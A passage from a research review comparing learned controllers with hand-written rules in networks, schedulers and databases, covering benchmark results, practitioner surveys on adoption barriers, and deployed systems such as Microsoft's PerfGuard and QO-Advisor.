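| Active inference (a planner with a hand-designed model) | 91% | 71% |
| Threshold rule that lowers quality when queues grow | 84% | 74% |
| Rule that sends work to the least busy machine | 84% | 44% |

DQN lost 44 points, the least-busy rule lost 40, and the threshold rule lost only 10, so DQN did much worse than one rule but only slightly worse than the other. The threshold rule probably did better because it could reduce quality under pressure, which the least-busy rule could not. DQN could also reduce quality and had trained on the heavy load, but it failed anyway. However, it trained for only ten episodes per setting, and Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times. Dustdar is an author of both this experiment and the one with nine predictions, so the two are not fully independent.

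Congestion control offers better rules to compare against, because researchers can run the same code that real computers use. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) tested the learned controllers Orca, Sage and Astraea against Cubic and BBRv3 on an emulated network. Every ten seconds, they randomly reset the bandwidth to between 1 and 100 megabits per second and the travel time of packets on the empty path to between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Over 50 runs, all three learned controllers delivered less data than Cubic and BBRv3. Astraea delivered less than half of what was possible, and Sage did worst. Orca and Astraea use the shortest travel time they have measured as their baseline, so when the path becomes longer, they treat the extra time as congestion and slow down.

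In a second experiment, Mazilu and colleagues kept the travel time fixed and randomly dropped up to 5% of packets. The learned controllers kept performing well, while Cubic slowed sharply and BBR's sending rate collapsed. BBR has a hand-set limit of 2% packet loss, which the average loss exceeded. This limit is likely another cliff in a readable rule, this time a widely deployed one. Hè and colleagues had found the reverse, with Sage collapsing on a lossy link that BBR kept nearly full. Their link lost packets only occasionally, which probably kept BBR below its limit.

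The strongest evidence in favour of learned controllers comes from *CCLab*. The adversarial program cut bandwidth use by 7 percentage points for Canopy and 12 for Orca, but by 17 to 19 for the hand-written controllers Cubic, Vegas and Illinois. LP, a hand-written controller for background transfers that gives way to other traffic by design, lost 30 points. The learned controllers adjusted faster when bandwidth changed. They also coped better when the program falsified the shortest travel time by up to 50%. Canopy lost 3 points and Orca 8, compared with about 10 for Vegas and 15 for BBR. But the true travel time stayed fixed throughout, so these tests did not include the kind of change that had misled Orca in the experiments by Mazilu and colleagues.

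Studies of databases and operating systems also compare learned controllers with deployed software, though mostly on average performance. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) found that query plans chosen with the best learned model ran 18.9% slower than the best possible plans. Plans chosen with the hand-written cost formulas of two PostgreSQL versions ran 16.2% and 24.9% slower. Lee and colleagues report that earlier learned optimisers did not match PostgreSQL on TPC-DS, a standard benchmark, but that their own did. *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* (2026) tested a learned scheduler on recorded traffic from Microsoft's cloud that it had not trained on. Its response times stayed close to those of Linux's standard schedulers.

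In these experiments, whether the learned controller or the rule failed worse depended on the disturbance and, at least as much, on the rule chosen for comparison. The experiments therefore do not support a general claim that learned controllers fail worse.

### What a fair comparison needs

Khilji and colleagues argue that a valid test must compare learned controllers with systems operators actually deploy, such as the default Kubernetes autoscalers or Google's Autopilot, on several kinds of workload taken from production records. They want researchers to report missed targets, reconfigurations, overloads and the slowest responses separately, so each operator can apply its own priorities. They also say researchers should justify their choice of comparison systems and disturbances before testing and publish enough material for others to repeat the work, and journals should treat negative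 results as evidence.

The experiments above suggest that researchers should also tune the hand-written rule as carefully as the learned controller, since changing the target from 50% to 60% reversed the result for Rossi. They should test each disturbance at several strengths, including mild ones, and measure how far each controller's performance drops from its own undisturbed level. Results should include the time each decision takes. On the video cluster, the active-inference controller took 115 milliseconds per decision under light load and the threshold rule took 0.05 milliseconds, though their average compliance was almost the same.

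Simple rules should be tried before learned controllers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends replaying the same recorded arrivals under each scheduling rule. It reports that in a replay of eleven weeks of traffic, a scheduling formula with four inputs performed within 0.1% of plain priority classes.

Simulators remain a weakness. *ScaleBench* (2026), which offers a testing platform for Kubernetes autoscalers, notes that simulation is still common in this field and that some studies never run their autoscaler on a real cluster. The simulators for DeepRM, Decima and Rossi model queues and arrivals but leave out programs competing for the same hardware, very short bursts and irregular timing. Khilji and colleagues argue that these omissions do not affect their relative comparisons, because both controllers face the same simulated conditions. That is true within the simulation, but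 in production an omitted effect could hurt one controller more than the other and change their order, as happened when Alomar and colleagues deployed two video controllers that a simulator had ranked in the wrong order.

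## What surveys say about barriers to adoption

The argument against adoption ends with the claim that operators keep the rule they know because they lack assurance about the model. Benchmarks can't test that claim, and Willinger and colleagues inferred it largely from operators' reluctance to deploy. Other researchers have since surveyed practitioners. Many respondents mention trust or the difficulty of checking results, but network staff more often name security and budgets. None of the surveys below asked people who run infrastructure about untested scenarios or sudden losses of performance, and most respondents already used the technology or were building it.

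### Network staff put security and budgets first

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a market research firm, surveyed 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe in November 2025, all of whom worked directly with their companies' network management tools. *AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026) reports the results. EMA prepared the report for vendors. Gigamon distributes the full version, and Broadcom distributes a shorter summary by McGillicuddy. Both companies sell network-monitoring products, so they benefit from figures that show strong demand.

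In two questions, EMA asked respondents which business issues and which technical issues had challenged their organization's ability to benefit from AI-driven network management. Respondents could choose several answers to each, and the table gives the most common ones.

| Business issue | Share | Technical issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or compliance risk | 46.1% | Data issues, such as quality and access | 31.7% |
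| Budget limitations | 38.6% | Network complexity | 29.5% |
| Implementation too slow or complex | 28.6% | Limited ability to audit or verify results | 27.3% |
| Cultural resistance or lack of trust | 28.4% | AI not trained enough on the respondent's network | 27.3% |
| Lack of support from executives | 24.5% | Problems connecting it with other systems | 22.1% |
| Unclear business value | 24.0% | AI too generic | 22.1% |

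A little over a quarter of respondents chose limited ability to audit or verify results, the answer closest to the black-box problem. Larger companies chose it more often. "Cultural resistance/lack of trust" is harder to interpret, because an engineer who prefers typing commands and one who has watched the tool fail would both choose it. Security, the most common answer, is also broad. McGillicuddy notes that it can cover worries about sending company data to a vendor as well as worries that an AI mistake will open a vulnerability. It may therefore include some fear of bad decisions.

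EMA also found that only 31.4% of respondents completely trusted the information they got from AI, while 64.2% trusted it somewhat and 3.9% distrusted it. Yet 46.5% said it gave false or mistaken insights somewhat or very often. People can tolerate frequent errors in a tool that gives advice because they can check the advice before acting on it. Engineers and architects reported mistakes more often than managers and executives, who made up more than half of the respondents, so the 46.5% figure may understate how often engineers and architects see mistakes.

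Among respondents who called their AI projects a complete success, 30.0% reported errors very often, compared with 10.2% of those who reported partial success. McGillicuddy suggests that the most successful organisations may be good at spotting mistakes. But the complete-success group was also about twice as likely to report errors very rarely (35.0% against 17.6%), so some respondents may prefer extreme answers. If so, the figure for complete trust is probably too high as well.

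EMA had run a similar survey of 250 IT professionals in 2023. According to TechTarget's *AI in network management poses challenges for network pros*, about 20% named a lack of trust, and network engineers were twice as likely to name it. The figure rose to 28.4% in 2025, but the newer answer also includes cultural resistance and different people responded, so the increase doesn't show that trust has fallen. In 2023, McGillicuddy explained the lack of trust by saying that network staff feared AI could replicate their skills. If he is right, part of the "lack of trust" in these surveys concerns jobs and has little to do with how a model behaves under unfamiliar conditions.

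IDC, another market research firm, published a survey of 516 respondents in April 2026. TechTarget's *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (2026) summarises a conference talk about it by IDC's Mark Leary. Respondents' main concerns about AI agents in networking were security, the complexity of deploying and managing them, integration, cost and limits on network data. The article does not report percentages for these concerns, the question wording or who sponsored the survey, if anyone. Opacity and unreliability are not on the list, but IDC may not have offered them as answers.

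### A high figure for trust, from a small group

The survey most favourable to the trust explanation comes from a project at Ericsson, a telecom equipment maker. *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption* (Shahedi, Khouzam et al., 2025) describes a year spent developing TMLL, a tool that uses machine learning to analyse traces, which are detailed recordings of what a computer system did while it ran. Engineers struggled to turn expert knowledge into useful conclusions, to fit the analysis into their routines and to trust results they could not check. The researchers had expected engineers to avoid trace analysis for other reasons, namely that the existing tools were too complex and required too much manual work.

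In a survey of 40 people in industry and universities, 77.5% chose quality and trust in results as a barrier to adoption, 75.0% chose the learning curve and required expertise, 55.0% chose integration with existing tools, and 42.5% chose documentation and support.

It is unclear what the respondents were agreeing to, because Shahedi and colleagues do not print the question and call the answers "adoption barriers" in one part of the paper and "adoption factors" or priorities in another. The difference matters because almost anybody choosing an analysis tool would say that the quality of its results is important, even if they had never rejected a tool over it. The top answer also combines accuracy with trust, although a model can be accurate and still be impossible to check.

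The sample was also small, with 40 respondents, and the top two answers were one person apart, 31 against 30. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample was not random. Even if it had been, the true share for the top answer could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. Twenty-two respondents were software developers, ten were researchers or students, and only two worked in operations, as DevOps or site reliability engineers. All 40 gave high ratings to four features of the kind TMLL offers, and 85% said they were likely to try it. Shahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have attracted people already interested in such tools, and that some practitioners may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

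The survey is still reasonable evidence that these mostly technical users want results they can check. In comments, practitioners asked how TMLL had reached its conclusions. But the tool only analyses recordings and suggests actions. Users could be more cautious about a controller that acts on its own, or less cautious if its results were easy to measure.

### Builders release models without knowing how they will behave

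People who build AI systems describe a different experience from people who buy network tools. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 about how they test, release and monitor models. Each engineer was responsible for at least one model in production, in fields such as finance, advertising, self-driving cars and cloud computing.

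The paper's title paraphrases an engineer at a large cloud company, who said they had no "good idea of how the model is going to behave" before production. The company therefore releases a model to test machines first, then to two successive groups of clusters, and finally to all customers. The engineer's description of a learned system that allocates computing resources is one of the few first-hand accounts of a learned controller in these studies. Fixed rules protect the most critical customers. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the company had to reserve resources for hospitals.

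Even after release, engineers may not learn quickly whether a model works. An engineer at a small finance company said that feedback on live predictions arrived at least two weeks late and sometimes never. Another, who worked on self-driving cars, described a bug that had swapped two variables in the training code. The model's training accuracy was high, and the team found the bug only because a colleague happened to spot it while reading the code.

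These engineers therefore confirm one part of the argument, that even experienced teams do not know from their tests how a model will behave in service. But their companies released the models anyway, in stages and under supervision, so this uncertainty is evidently not enough to prevent adoption. Since Shankar and colleagues interviewed only people with models in production, the study can't show how many other companies faced the same uncertainty and gave up.

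In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and received 306 survey responses between July and October. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses (28%) about systems in production or in a pilot. Most respondents did not state what stage their system had reached, so this percentage does not show what share of the systems were deployed. The study received gifts from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Intel, which sell AI products or the hardware to run them.

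There is little survey evidence for the best-known finding, that reliability is the top challenge. Pan and colleagues asked respondents to sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Only 29 people with deployed systems did so, and 11 of them (37.9%) put "core technical performance" first. That category includes reliability, but also speed, the ability to handle more users and limits on computing resources. Five people put compliance and user trust first, and one chose transparency and governance, the category that includes explainability.

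This low ranking for explainability suggests that teams with a working system treat explanation as less urgent than getting consistent results. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, since someone who wants a readable model because they expect it to be more reliable might rank reliability first.

The interviews are stronger evidence that testing matters. Seven of the 20 teams had incomplete test coverage and relied on experts to review outputs while they built their own test sets. Fifteen had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers). One team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break agents that had been working.

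### Whether anyone asked about untested scenarios

The argument against adoption is about untested scenarios and abrupt failures, which are more specific than a lack of trust. Operators' answers about each fear could support it, but none of the surveys of network staff asked about the two separately.

The answer in EMA's survey closest to the problem of untested scenarios is that the AI was not trained enough on the respondent's own network, which 27.3% chose. This could mean that the network produces conditions that weren't in the model's training data, or that the company hasn't finished setting up the product. An architect at a large retailer gave EMA a more direct example in an interview. The retailer's 40,000 sites are supposed to be identical, but people change the cabling or add unauthorised equipment, so a test at one site is a weak guide to another. The architect thought full automation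 could work if the sites really were the same.

In their survey, Pan and colleagues define reliability partly as correct behaviour in "diverse and unpredictable environments". This definition covers untested scenarios well, but respondents had to rank reliability together with the other parts of core technical performance.

*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 practitioners who build machine-learning systems to pick the five most common challenges with models in production. The list included out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ from what the model trained on.

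| Challenge in production | Chosen by, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Silent failure: wrong results without an error message | 19 |
| Out-of-distribution data | 17 |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | 17 |
| Unpredictable output | 15 |
| Uncertainty about the model's answers | 12 |

Participants chose opacity and unfamiliar data equally often, which gives some support to both parts of the argument. However, the researchers were also asking for opinions on safeguards they had designed, including detectors for out-of-distribution data and explanations of the model's output, and the choices on the list were close to the problems those safeguards address. Participants also rated "out-of-distribution data" among the hardest machine-learning terms to understand or communicate, so those who chose it may not all have meant the same thing. Most of the application areas they named, such as health,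 education and finance, were far from infrastructure. Only 33 of the 85 people who agreed to take part finished the survey.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners. Seventy percent had met problems in production, and they described these in their own words. Declining or incorrect model output made up 38% of the problems described, with causes that included changes in the data and unseen edge cases. Slow responses made up another 25%. Because respondents raised unfamiliar conditions unprompted, their answers are better evidence that the problem is real than if they had chosen it from a list. However, the survey covers problems that arise after adoption, so it doesn't show what prevents adoption.

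Neither survey measured how suddenly failures began. A silent failure is one that raises no alarm, and it may begin suddenly or develop over months. Naveed and colleagues asked how long it took to find and fix a problem, and 16% of respondents said less than a day, 44% one or two days, and 39% three days or more. Even one day would be far too long if a network controller hit a performance cliff. But the respondents worked on many kinds of system, and a team that runs a network would probably notice an outage much sooner than another team would notice that its shopping recommendations had got worse.

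### Preferences and decisions

What people say they want from automation depends heavily on the question. EMA asked how ready organisations were to let their existing AI tools act on the network without human involvement. Of the respondents, 47.6% wanted to do this extensively, 50.0% wanted it only for low-risk operations and 2.0% did not want it at all. These answers describe what organisations want rather than how ready they are, and a company that wants a self-running network may still be years away from allowing one.

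The people EMA interviewed at length were more guarded, and four of the five had reservations about letting AI act alone. The retailer's architect would not let it decide on configuration changes, and an engineer at a large bank said people there were more comfortable using it for recommendations and analysis.

In IDC's survey, 46% wanted tools that choose and carry out actions, while 41% wanted tools that only guide them. In the Ericsson study, only 20.0% preferred fully automated analysis, and 67.5% preferred partial automation that left the user in control. The two groups were judging different products, so the gap is weak evidence about whether opinion has changed.

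Reports of what companies have done are more informative. TechTarget, citing IDC figures, reports that AI automated 31% of network tasks in offices and branches in 2025, but only 23% in data centres and cloud networks. This is consistent with operators being more careful where a failure does more damage, but it could equally reflect the greater complexity of data centres. The article does not explain the difference.

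Pan and colleagues also found that, of 60 deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Agents had more freedom across the full set of responses, which includes prototypes and research systems. Of 31 respondents who described how they checked quality, 74% relied on people to review the results. Six of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in online services and writes a report, and an engineer decides what to change.

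These restrictions are stronger evidence than a stated preference, because each one reduces the labour that the agent saves. Teams adopted them partly because agents are unreliable, but they also limited the number of steps to keep response times down. Two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to approve an action. Most learned controllers could not use this safeguard. A congestion controller, for example, has to choose a sending rate many times a second.

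Shankar and colleagues think the widely repeated claim that 90% of machine-learning models never reach production is misleading. Engineers try many versions of a model and release only the best, so a company would discard most versions even if it had no difficulty with adoption.

### The operators nobody asked

A company that refuses every model it can't inspect is unlikely to appear in these surveys. When EMA asked its 458 respondents about vendors' AI products, the answers ranged from daily use (59.0%) to evaluation for future adoption (3.7%). None of the answers covered companies that had looked at the products and rejected them. The 2023 survey covered people who already engaged with AI to some extent. If opacity is the decisive barrier for some operators, samples like these will understate it.

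The surveys also differ in the jobs their respondents held. In EMA's survey, 31% of respondents worked in network engineering, 22% were executives, and 16% worked in AI and data teams. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 11% were DevOps engineers, who both develop software and run the systems. People who build models can describe how they fail, but they may not have the authority to put one in charge of a network, and they may not have to answer for an outage it causes.

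None of these surveys sampled electricity or telecom operators as a group. Oil, gas and utility companies supplied 7.6% of EMA's respondents, or about 35 people, and McGillicuddy gives no separate results for them. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on so few people could be off by 17 points. EMA's list of industries covers nearly all 458 respondents and has no category for telecom or cloud providers, so the survey mostly reached manufacturers, banks, retailers and other companies that run networks for their own use. The argument applies most clearly to telecom and cloud providers, whose business is running infrastructure.

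A network manager at a large energy company told EMA that the company was not yet spending money on AI from networking vendors because its data was poor and its network was too old for any model to navigate. Staff also hesitated to use chatbots for technical work because much of the information they would have to enter is regulated. The manager was undecided about self-running networks. Human error had caused all of the company's outages, which favoured automation, but one outage, which began with a faulty new firewall rule, took several people working together to solve. The manager did not mention opacity, and the firewall rule was a hand-written rule that failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

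Researchers could test the argument much more directly by interviewing operators who removed a learned controller or considered one and decided against it. They could ask which scenarios worried the operators, whether anyone had seen an abrupt failure, and what evidence would have changed the decision. The table shows what the existing studies cover.

| Study | Who answered | What it can support | What it cannot support |
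|---|---|---|---|
| McGillicuddy, EMA survey of 2025 | 458 network staff, managers and executives | Difficulty checking results is a common complaint, behind security and budgets | That fear of performance cliffs prevents adoption |
| TechTarget on EMA's 2023 survey | 250 IT professionals who engaged with AI | Network engineers were more likely than others to report a lack of trust | That trust fell between 2023 and 2025 |
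| TechTarget on IDC's 2026 survey | 516 respondents | Opinion is split between tools that act and tools that advise | How common each concern is |
| Shahedi and colleagues | 40 people, mostly developers | These users want results they can check | How many operators rejected a tool for lack of trust |
| Pan and colleagues | Builders of 86 deployed agents, plus 20 teams | Many teams limit what agents do and keep people involved | Why other teams did not deploy, or how operators view fast controllers |
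| Shankar and colleagues | 18 engineers with models in production | Companies release models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict | How many companies decided against release |
| Abdelkader and colleagues | 30 practitioners, mostly builders | Unfamiliar data and silent failures are familiar problems | How infrastructure operators decide |
| Naveed and colleagues | 91 machine-learning practitioners | Problems after release are common, and fixing them often takes days | That these problems deter adoption |

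## Learned components that reached production, and other reasons adoption is slow

Some operators have used learned components, including neural networks that nobody can interpret, to control live systems. Opacity alone therefore does not rule a model out.

### What the deployed models decide

*Defining AI-Native Systems* lists six uses of machine learning that have reached production, shown in the first six rows of the table below. It describes them as narrow projects that specialist teams built and maintain by hand. The paper does not discuss the consequences of a mistake in each case, so the last two columns of those rows are inferences from what each decision does.

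Some rows need background. A content-delivery network keeps copies of popular files on servers near users. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and several share one physical server. In a large server, each processor reaches its own memory faster than memory attached to another processor.

The last three rows come from companies' accounts of their own systems. *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a Huawei controller for Wi-Fi networks. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) covers six years of running Compira Labs' system for tuning congestion control. QO-Advisor adjusts query plans at Microsoft.

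| Component | What the model decides | Cost of a wrong decision | Can operators undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory allocation in server programs | Where to put new data, based on how long the program will need it | Wasted memory, because one long-lived item can keep a whole block occupied | Usually only when the program releases the item |
| Flash-cache admission | Whether an item is worth writing to flash storage | A slower read later, or needless wear on the drive | They can delete the item but not reverse the wear |
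| Content-delivery caching | Which stored file to discard when space runs out | A slower download from a more distant server | Yes, the next request can bring the file back |
| Virtual-machine placement inside a server | Which processor and memory the machine uses | Slower memory access | Yes, by moving the machine, which takes time |
| Virtual-machine scheduling | Which server hosts the machine, based on how long it will run | Spare capacity stuck on servers that nobody can empty | Yes, by moving the machine or waiting for it to end |
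| Learned index | Where a database keeps a record | A longer search around the predicted place | Yes, the search corrects the error |
| Huawei's Wi-Fi controller | The channel and bandwidth of each access point | Interference and slow connections | Yes, at the next decision ten minutes later |
| Compira's tuning system | A few settings of a hand-designed congestion controller | Stalled video or slow downloads for a group of users | Yes, within 10–20 minutes |
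| QO-Advisor | Which one optimiser rule to switch on or off for a recurring job | A slower job | Yes, before the job's next run |

In all nine cases, a single mistake does little harm, and operators can correct most mistakes soon afterwards. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a model can fail often and still be worth using if each failure does little harm. But many small mistakes at once can add up to serious harm. If traffic changes and a caching model discards the wrong files for an hour, for example, the distant servers have to handle the extra requests. The list is also a biased sample, because companies have little reason to publish accounts of learned components they withdrew.

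Huawei's controller is the clearest example of operators letting an opaque model act alone. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning reconfigures live Wi-Fi networks every ten minutes, and it had been running for months when Iacoboaiea and colleagues wrote about it. It needed more than a million trial decisions to learn, which would have taken years on a real network and given users bad connections. In a simulator, training took about eight hours on a GPU. Records from real networks could not replace the simulator because the previous algorithm changed settings only once a day and had tried few configurations, so the engineers used real measurements to calibrate the simulator instead. Opacity did not stop the project, though their paper lists explainability and trust among the five challenges of deployment.

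Compira's system keeps the learned part away from the fast decisions. The congestion controller itself follows a formula that scores each sending rate:

score = α × rate^δ − β × rate × packet loss − γ × rate × growth in delay

The sender keeps adjusting its rate in whichever direction raises its score. Every 10 to 20 minutes, a learning program in the cloud adjusts a few parameters for each group of destinations. Engineers know what each parameter does. For example, raising β makes the sender back off more when packets are lost, and the engineers set a minimum for β so that the program cannot gain speed by crowding out other traffic. If results stay poor, the system returns to settings known to be safe.

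In tests on live traffic, the median time to download a game in North America fell by more than 50% compared with BBR. In two Latin American countries, the share of viewing time spent waiting for video to reload fell by 24% and 29% compared with Cubic. These are the vendor's own results, and each comparison used one server per method.

### Routine use and trials in scheduling

*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a review that distinguishes adoption from successful trials, which are easily mistaken for it. Its later version covers work found up to August 2026. The highest category requires documented routine or sustained use in an ongoing process. The next covers pilots, physical experiments and testbeds without evidence of routine use.

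Four learned systems reached the highest category, all in manufacturing. One plans assembly at Lenovo, and the others schedule photolithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), a plant that breaks down naphtha, and work in a chip factory. Lenovo's system covers four plants and 43 production lines, and human planners can review and change its plans. The photolithography system ran for a year in a real factory, where the software chose between its schedule and a rule-based one.

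The second category contains one manufacturing experiment and four computing systems, including Decima, the learned cluster scheduler whose reported 21% gain came from a 25-machine cluster. The review found no learned computing scheduler in routine use, so counting every test on real machines as a deployment would wrongly suggest that computing is as far along as manufacturing.

That absence is weak evidence about how common such schedulers are. Liu and colleagues analysed 148 works, of which 58 came from their systematic search and 90 were added separately. They warn that their counts do not estimate how often companies deploy these systems. *Defining AI-Native Systems* does list a deployed scheduler for virtual machines. The review is better evidence that researchers often report no evaluation beyond a testbed.

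### Why a faster average was not enough at Microsoft

Microsoft's work on its query optimiser gives the most detailed account of the obstacles to putting a promising model into production. The optimiser produces a query plan, a list of steps for computing the requested answer. Two plans can give the same answer but use very different amounts of computing resources.

Suppose a shop has 100 million orders from 1 million customers, and somebody wants the total spent by customers in Oslo. One plan matches all 100 million orders with their customers and then keeps the Oslo ones. A second plan finds the Oslo customers first and then looks up their orders one by one. With 1,000 customers in Oslo and 100 orders each, that takes only 100,000 lookups. But if the optimiser chooses the second plan because it expects 1,000 customers, and there are actually 500,000, the plan needs 50 million lookups and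 could be slower than reading the whole table once. Better row estimates therefore help many queries, but an occasional bad estimate can make a query that used to run well much slower.

SCOPE, Microsoft's internal data engine, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day on hundreds of thousands of machines. More than 60% are recurring jobs, which run the same steps on new data. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) explains that users expect these jobs to perform predictably. It warns that if even 1% of jobs (at least 1,000 a day) became slower, complaints could overwhelm the product team.

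*PerfGuard* (Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues) reports that Microsoft saw some jobs slow down with each of four learned features: models that estimated row counts, models that estimated costs, models that chose how many machines to use, and a method for steering the choice of plan. It attributes the slowdowns to training models to perform well on average, and to the unfamiliar plans that learned models lead to. The components also affect one another, so a learned cost model may behave differently when its inputs come from a learned row estimator instead of the old one.

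Microsoft's existing safeguard was to rerun a sample of production jobs with both the old and the new optimiser before each release. This meant tens of thousands of test runs, and engineers had to investigate hundreds of slowdowns by hand, yet the sample still did not represent the whole workload. Releasing a feature to one group of customers at a time was no easier, because important customers first wanted to know which slowdowns to expect, and nobody could predict those with learned models.

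### How PerfGuard chose jobs to test

PerfGuard tries to predict which jobs a new feature will slow down, so that engineers can spend their test runs on the promising ones. It works from the difference between two plans:

1. Produce a plan for each job with the old optimiser and another with the learned feature switched on. This is cheap because nobody has to run the job.
2. Have a neural network compare the plans and predict the change in cost.
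3. Drop the jobs that it expects to become slower. They keep their old plans.
4. Rank the remaining jobs and test as many as the budget allows before release.

The network predicts a score between −1 and 1:

score = (old cost − new cost) ÷ (old cost + new cost)

A job whose cost falls from 60 to 40 scores 0.2, and one whose cost rises from 60 to 180 scores −0.5. Predicting the difference is easier than predicting either cost. For instance, if the new plan leaves out a high-cost step that moves data between machines, its total cost is probably lower, whatever the other steps cost.

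Ammerlaan and colleagues used 4,000 jobs that had run both with and without learned row estimates. They trained models on 80% of the jobs and tested them on the rest. The best network correctly predicted whether the learned estimates would speed up or slow down a job 58% of the time, not far above chance. It caught 69% of the slowdowns, but only 57% of its warnings were right. On Spark, another data engine, the best model caught 21 of 30 slowdowns.

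Such modest accuracy can still save money because a test run follows the prediction. At the paper's recommended setting, engineers test 60% of the jobs and save 30% of the testing cost, and about 5% of the selected jobs turn out slower. The paper's summary of the results gives a higher figure of about 20% wrong selections. The evaluation used past test runs, so it does not show how many slowdowns PerfGuard would prevent in production.

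PerfGuard's network is itself opaque, but opacity matters much less for a model that only decides what to test. If the network wrongly rejects a job, the job keeps its old plan and misses a possible improvement. If it wrongly recommends a job, a test run can expose the mistake.

### One rule at a time

The SCOPE optimiser builds plans with 256 rules, most of which engineers can switch on or off for a particular job. Expert users already did this by hand, for up to 9% of jobs on some days. Microsoft researchers first automated it by trying 1,000 random combinations of settings for each recurring job, running the ten expected to use the fewest resources, and keeping the fastest. Some jobs took up to 90% less time.

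This method failed before it reached production. It was expensive and did not reliably catch slowdowns in advance. When a job slowed down, debugging was almost impossible because the combination had changed many rules at once and nobody knew which one mattered. The search used only random trials and no neural network. The difficulty in debugging came from changing so many rules together, so a more readable learning algorithm would not have removed it.

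QO-Advisor, the replacement, changes at most one rule per job. Once a day it does the following:

1. For each job, find the rules that could alter its plan. There are about ten on average, which leaves about eleven choices, including no change.
2. A contextual bandit, a model that picks one option and learns only from the result of that pick, suggests a change.
3. The optimiser produces a new plan, and the system drops the suggestion if the estimated cost does not fall.
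4. The system test-runs one representative job from each group of similar jobs, within a fixed budget.
5. A linear regression uses the amounts of data read and written in that run to predict the future change in processing time. The change passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
6. The optimiser applies the approved change the next time the job runs.

Engineers do not need to understand how the bandit weighs its inputs. They can read its output, which amounts to "switch off rule 87 for this job", check the effect, and reverse the change. The model also runs outside the optimiser, so it does not delay queries.

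The last check exists because signals that were easier to get proved misleading. In a test of 950 jobs, Zhang and colleagues found no real correlation between the optimiser's estimated saving and the change in running time. A single test run was not reliable either. When they ran the same jobs ten times without changes, running time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of them. In an early trial, over 40% of jobs slowed down when the researchers repeated them a week later. The regression on data volumes did better. Of the jobs it predicted would save more than 10% of processing time, 85% did, and 91% saved at least some.

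In a final test before release, they applied the changes to 70 jobs from one day of a production workload.

| Measure | Total change | Best job | Worst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time, summed over all machines | −14.3% | about −50% | +15% |
| Time until the job finished | −8.9% | about −90% | about +45% |

Under the earlier method, the worst job needed 100% more processing time. Because of these results, Microsoft enabled QO-Advisor by default for that workload in November 2021.

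About 20% of the 70 jobs took longer to finish, so some slowdowns were evidently acceptable. Typically only about 5% of a workload's distinct jobs have an approved change, so those that slow down make up about 1% of the total. Zhang and colleagues said that slowdowns at this level could overwhelm the product team. Many of these slowdowns were probably too small for users to tell apart from ordinary variation.

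The overall benefit is also smaller because only that 5% of jobs is affected. If those jobs are of average size, a 14.3% saving on them is about 0.7% of the workload's processing time. That would free the equivalent of about 700 machines in a fleet of 100,000, but less than half a machine in a fleet of 50.

### Learned query optimisation in 2026

QO-Advisor's approach, in which machine learning adjusts an existing optimiser, has become the usual one. Tian calls it the "pacemaker approach", as opposed to the "heart transplant approach" of replacing the optimiser. Industry remains hesitant about learned query optimisation, and a small number of slower queries can still prevent adoption, however good the average performance is.

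Several commercial databases now learn from past queries. Microsoft's SQL Server compares its row estimates with the actual counts, then adjusts whether it assumes columns are independent, partly correlated or fully correlated when the same query runs again. It also learns how much parallelism to use, and it can return to the last good plan if a query slows down. Google's BigQuery uses earlier runs to improve plans. Amazon's Redshift chooses which intermediate results to store for reuse, and Databricks uses machine learning to keep its table statistics up to date. Tian, who works at Microsoft, gives no figures for how many customers use these features or how much they gain. These examples do show that vendors ship learned components when the old optimiser stays in place.

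Large language models have made less progress. Tian describes their use inside optimisers as experimental at best, because they are slow, expensive and not reliably correct. They can also rewrite a query before it reaches the optimiser. *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify Soundness of LLM-Based Query Rewrites* (Narasayya and Chaudhuri, 2026) measures how requiring a proof for every rewrite affects the gains.

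The researchers collected 116 queries from four SQL Server customers and had two OpenAI models write alternatives. Among the rewrites that returned the same results on the customer's current data, the best one cut the running time of the median query by 29%. Those rewrites could still return different results once the data changed, so the researchers tried to prove equivalence with the optimiser's own rules, more than 325 in all, each of which preserves a query's meaning. They generated the variants of the original query and its rewrite that these rules allow. If the two sets shared a variant, the queries were equivalent, and if not, the result was "unknown".

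The method proved that 37% of more than 3,100 rewritten queries were equivalent to the originals. An earlier proof tool had proved none of the rewrites of real-world queries. When only proven rewrites were allowed, the median gain fell from 29% to 2%, though one query in ten still ran at least 63% faster. The gain fell because the automatic check can prove only some of the good rewrites, and nobody has time to check thousands by hand. Opacity is not the cause, since a rewritten query is ordinary code that an engineer can read.

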